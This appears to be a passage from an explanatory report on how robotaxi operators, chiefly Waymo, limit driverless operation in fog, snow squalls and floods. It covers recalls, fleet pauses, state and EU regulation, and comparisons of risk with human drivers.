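A threshold works only if real objects tend to score higher than empty background. Suppose fog hides a pedestrian so completely that her patch of the image looks like any other patch of fog. Her patch is then as likely to pass any given threshold as an empty one. If the image has 10,000 patches, a threshold low enough to give her an 80 per cent chance of being reported would also let through about 8,000 empty patches, so the reports would not help the planner locate her.

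Further training can't help a network detect a person if the image would be the same without them, because the network would have to give different answers for identical images. If a faint trace of the person remains, combining frames may recover it. Averaging 16 frames reduces random noise to a quarter, but a car at 50 km/h moves about 7 metres in the half second this takes, so the software has to correct for that movement.

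Some of the objects in the 11 to 18 per cent were probably visible but small, partly hidden or unlike anything in the training set, and a better detector might find them. For the rest, the car needs information that the image doesn't contain, such as a radar return, a warning from the road crew or a view from closer up.

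## Limiting operation to contexts where the system has been shown to work

A company can keep a car out of fog that would hide a pedestrian from all of the car's sensors. The operational design domain describes the conditions the system was designed for, but the company has to enforce it. It can do so before a trip, during the trip, and when the car crosses one of the domain's limits.

Before a trip, dispatch software can compare the route with forecasts, maps and closure lists, then reroute the car, refuse the trip or pause the whole service. These checks depend on accurate lists. Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reports that a Waymo car drove into a Denver farmers' market in 2026 because it mistook a displaced closure sign for the edge of the road. Waymo has since adjusted its closure timing, presumably so that its cars start avoiding the street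 before the stalls go up.

A company can run its cars day to day within much tighter limits than a regulator has approved. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities commission, sets out the company's approved domain in that state. The domain covers all types of road, all speed limits, all hours and all rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. Waymo can restrict its cars further by time, place or weather. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company stopped its Bay Area service on 23 November 2026 before a forecast rainstorm.

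During the trip, the car has to check the conditions itself. The Denver Gazette (2025) explains that Waymo infers the weather from its cars' sensors, so the company doesn't have to guess whether it is raining a mile away. If a car is outside its limits, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, the safest stable state available when it can't continue, which is usually a stop.

### A snow squall halfway through a trip

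A snow squall is a short, intense burst of snow and wind that can reduce visibility from kilometres to tens of metres within minutes. Suppose a company allows its cars to drive in light snow, but not when visibility is below 500 metres. A car picks up a passenger at 5.20 pm in dry weather. The forecast gives a one-in-ten chance of squalls somewhere in the city. Cancelling trips at that level of risk would close the service on many afternoons without squalls, so the car sets off. Ten minutes later, visibility falls steadily from 2,000 metres to 100 metres over three minutes.

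The car has to estimate visibility from what its sensors can still detect, and the estimate jumps with each gust or passing lorry. To avoid stopping for every gust, the software averages the estimate over the last minute. The average drops below 500 metres about 30 seconds after the true visibility does. By then the true visibility is about 180 metres, and at 50 km/h the car has driven more than 400 metres outside its domain.

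The car also needs time to find somewhere to stop. If that takes 90 seconds and the company wants the car parked before visibility reaches 500 metres, the alarm has to go off when the average is still about 1,760 metres. The British list of operating conditions classes snow with more than a kilometre of visibility as light, so an alarm set that high would end many trips in the light snow that the company meant to allow.

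Reports from other cars can reduce the delay. Waymo describes each of its vehicles as a mobile weather station that shares its measurements with the rest of the fleet in its city. These reports help later cars more than the first one to reach the squall. They also help with limits that no single car can check, such as California's "widespread" snow or ice, because a car on a ploughed street can't tell whether nearby streets are covered in snow. But the reports depend on sensors and software whose performance the snow may already have degraded without the system detecting it.

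### Choosing where to stop

The simplest response to crossing the limit is for the robotaxi to stop in its lane, but drivers behind it in the same squall may not be able to stop in time. Suppose one is travelling at 50 km/h on packed snow, with a friction coefficient of 0.2 and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. By the stopping formula used in the NIST stop-sign tests, that driver needs about 71 metres to stop. If visibility is 50 metres, the driver hits the stopped robotaxi at about 32 km/h. At 40 km/h the same driver would just manage to stop, so the danger comes mainly from people who haven't slowed down enough.

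Driving on to a car park or side street avoids this danger but keeps the car moving in conditions it wasn't designed for. Driving on is safer if

(crash risk per km × distance) + risk at the new place < risk of stopping here

If 200 vehicles pass the stopped car in half an hour, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it, the total risk is about 1 in 500. Suppose a safe car park is a kilometre away. If the car crashes 100 times per million kilometres in a squall, driving there carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is about 20 times safer than staying put. At 2,000 crashes per million kilometres, the two risks are equal. The company is unlikely to know which figure is closer to the truth, because its cars are not supposed to drive in squalls.

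The stopping place can also be worse than it looks on a map. Waymo's cars choose where to pull over by combining stored maps with what they detect at the time, such as an open stretch of kerb. After heavy snow, ploughs may have left a snowbank along that kerb. Waymo says its cars can identify snowbanks and drive around them, but that it is still refining where they pick up and drop off passengers (Hunt, 2026, *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*).

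Remote assistance can help with a difficult stop. Waymo describes a team that gives the car information and suggestions on request, such as how to get around an obstruction or make a multi-point turn. Staff can also play messages through the car's outside speakers. In the squall, an agent might know from a weather map that the snow will pass in ten minutes, or from another car that a nearby car park is clear. But an agent who relies on the car's cameras sees the same white image that the software receives, and may be no better at finding a pedestrian in it.

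### The flooded-road recall

In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 automated driving systems because of how they responded to floods. According to its filing with NHTSA, an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected the water, classed it as potentially impassable, slowed down and kept going. The filing does not describe the outcome, but ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that the car was swept into a creek in San Antonio. Nobody was hurt.

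Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The defect was in how the cars responded to water they had detected on faster roads. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps to keep cars off faster roads where and when flooding was more likely. In terms of the weighted average, this reduced the cars' exposure to floods but did not change their failure rate in them.

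That was a sensible first step, because a company can change a limit within hours, while new software takes longer to write and test. It was also incomplete. NHTSA's reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), says the final remedy was still under development and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

Later that month, a storm in Atlanta showed how weather limits can fail. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that Rachael Knudsen, one of the paper's journalists, got stuck three times on what should have been a 20-minute ride. Waymo told the paper that the flooding began before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory, one of the signals the company uses.

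The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, and an agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, Knudsen said, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and it later chose the deeper of two flooded lanes under a bridge. If she judged the speed correctly, the car had either failed to detect the water or badly misjudged it, which is a different fault from the one in the filing. The paper says the agent reversed the car "manually", but Waymo describes remote assistance as giving suggestions to the software, and a passenger could not have told which had happened.

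Waymo did not answer the paper's question about flooding from a burst water main. No weather limit would keep a car from encountering that kind of flood, so the car has to recognise the water and stop.

### When one storm stops a whole fleet

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one Waymo car blocking a flooded intersection in San Francisco and another disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) also reports a car that stopped in a flooded crossing, forcing other traffic to drive around it, and one that waited in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside. Waymo paused the service at about 11 am.

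Stopping in or near the water was probably safer for the passengers than driving on, as the car in San Antonio had done. But each stopped car took up road space that buses and ambulances might need. In 2023, several Waymo cars also pulled over in heavy fog in San Francisco and held up traffic, according to the Denver Gazette.

A storm also overloads the agents who help the cars. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars in a city, and each needs five minutes of an agent's time once every 20 hours. That makes 50 requests an hour, which keeps about four agents busy, so a team of ten has ample spare capacity. If a squall then stops 600 cars at once and each needs five minutes, the ten agents will need five hours to help them all, even with no other calls. Sizing the team by average demand fails here because the storm affects all the cars together, so their requests aren't independent. Multiplying the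 average miss rates of two sensors fails for the same reason.

Recovery crews also have to drive through the storm. Waymo said only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were held up. Even so, the first estimate Knudsen received for roadside help was 54 minutes.

A company can reduce the strain by acting earlier. It can stop accepting trips when the risk rises, let cars finish trips they have started, and send empty cars to a depot. Five days after the November flooding, Waymo suspended its service at 4 am, before the next storm, and said this would help keep roads clear for emergency crews. Some early pauses will prove unnecessary, and passengers lose the service on days when walking or waiting for a bus is most unpleasant.

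### Waymo's move into snow

Denver is the first city with substantial snowfall where Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* puts Denver's average snowfall at about 56 inches a year, compared with less than five in Nashville, previously the coldest city in the service. It also gives a lower 30-year average of 47 inches at Denver's airport.

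A year before the launch, David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, told officials in Boston that the company had not yet validated driverless operation in falling snow or with snow on the ground, the Denver Gazette reported in September 2025. By early October, Waymo was preparing to carry passengers during Denver's winter months, according to Gigafact's *Does Waymo plan to offer driverless cars in Denver even during winters?* (2025).

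Later that October Waymo described how it planned to offer its service in snow. It had already driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snowy conditions in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It would add simulation and closed-course tests of situations such as losing grip on ice. It would then open the service under guidelines on when cars may operate in local conditions. Waymo's *From the road* (2025), published on 20 November, says the company was still validating its newest system for snow and ice.

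That mileage is useful for finding faults but provides little evidence about crash rates. By the rule of three, even 90,000 miles in snow without an injury crash would only show that the injury crash rate was below about 33 per million miles, almost nine times the human average in Waymo's comparison. Waymo must have driven further in snow during the following winter, but it doesn't appear to have published a figure.

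Waymo had less snow for testing in Denver than it had planned. Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, reports that the winter of testing there was warm and dry. Waymo replied that its cars had driven in heavy lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast, and that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet. This argument is reasonable for falling snow, which scatters a laser pulse in Minneapolis much as it does in Denver, but weaker for ploughing and road closures. The company told Hunt that it was learning how each city responds to snow, so by its own account part of the task is local.

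Waymo opened the Denver service in September 2026. TNW reports that the company did not say whether the cars would drive in snow, only that they are designed to come to a safe stop when conditions get worse. City officials said the fleet has 60 vehicles, a new model called the Ojai, and covers 50 square miles. Police knew of four minor crashes in Denver, none of them Waymo's fault.

None of this shows how the cars cope with snow. On 23 November the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions, but it did not say whether the Denver cars carried passengers when it snowed. Roadworks add to the uncertainty, since a city official said that Waymo cars had also driven into active paving work, including wet asphalt. In KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026), Scott Moura, a professor at Berkeley, answered only "we'll see" when asked whether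 the cars would be safer in bad weather with road construction.

### Who sets the limits

According to TNW, the European Union makes weather limits part of the approval a vehicle needs before it can go on the road. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 includes environmental restrictions in its definition of the operational design domain. At the edge of that domain, the system must carry out a manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition. TNW, citing Germany's approval authority, also reports that small-series approval is capped at 1,500 fully automated vehicles a year across the EU. Waymo will face these rules in Munich, where it wants to run a service by late 2027. The United Nations rules of June 2026 have not yet been in effect through a northern winter.

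In the United States, the rules depend largely on the state. California defines a system's operating domain by area, road type, speed and weather. The company describes its own domain, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves it. The state's definition of a minimal risk condition covers cases where the system fails or a human driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. Leaving the domain isn't part of that definition, but Waymo states that its cars are designed to reach a minimal risk condition in that case too.

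Waymo's published description of its California domain includes "all rain, fog" without giving a failure rate for either. The DMV may have received more detailed evidence. Waymo says it completes a validation process before starting driverless operation in any new area, but a new context can also arise in an area it already serves. San Francisco had been part of the service for years before the floods of November 2026.

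The DMV can also withdraw permission to operate in a context. That month it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways, calling their repeated entries into active roadworks an imminent hazard. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger rides, and will last until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem. The department's statement, as Kelety quotes it, doesn't specify how many closures the cars must handle correctly. The department could, for example, require 3,000 in a row, the number needed under the rule of three for a limit of one failure in 1,000. Waymo could collect these with trained staff behind the wheel, since it still operates staffed cars on motorways.

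Colorado leaves much more to the company. Denver officials told a council committee that a 2017 state law prevents cities from regulating automated vehicles or requiring companies to share data. According to Denver7, the state issued Waymo's permit under the luxury limousine heading because it had no application form for automated vehicles. Waymo ticked a box to certify that its technology was safe, and no public official assessed the claim. So in the city where snow matters most, Waymo decides when it is safe to drive in snow. Officials expect changes to the state law as early as 2027.

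The federal government acts mainly after something has gone wrong. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage. After a recall they have to report more, and NHTSA told Waymo that its flood recall would require eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. A recall can cover a company's whole fleet. Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). But a recall starts from a known defect, so it doesn't require a company to show in advance that its cars can handle snow.

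### The objection from human drivers

Critics of strict limits can point to cases like that of Knudsen, who finished her journey through the Atlanta floods in an Uber with a human driver. When a robotaxi company stops service in bad weather, its passengers may still travel by road, and human drivers also do worse in snow. If the robotaxi would have been safer than the Uber, the limit increased the danger.

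This objection is serious because Waymo's record shows a large safety margin over human drivers. If snow doubled the human rate from 3.77 to about 7.5 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate would have to be 11 times its usual 0.67 to match it.

But some passengers would stay at home. Suppose that without robotaxis, people would make 60 per cent of the same journeys with human drivers and cancel the rest. For each million miles of robotaxi trips the company cancelled, human drivers would cover 600,000 miles and have about 4.5 injury crashes. Running the robotaxis would lead to more injury crashes than cancelling the trips if their injury crash rate were above 4.5 per million miles, nearly seven times their usual rate. People can also be harmed by staying at home, for example by missing a shift or a hospital appointment, and a full comparison would include this.

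No one knows whether Waymo's cars become three times worse in snow or thirty times worse. Their good record comes from cities with almost no snow, and snow can affect software far more than people, as it did on the ploughed motorway in Minnesota. The comparison therefore has to use rates for Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same snowy streets, and neither side of the argument has those rates.

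A permanent ban on driving in snow would prevent anyone from learning whether the system can handle it. Companies can instead expand the permitted conditions in steps, starting with supervised driving, then allowing driverless trips in light snow on slow, ploughed streets, and moving on only when failures there are few enough. Missed signs and late braking would provide evidence within weeks, but crash rates would take much longer. A comparison with the human average requires 800,000 miles without an injury crash. At 150 miles a day each, Denver's 60 cars would need about 90 snowy days to drive that far. That would probably take several winters, although a larger fleet or data from other snowy cities would reduce the time.
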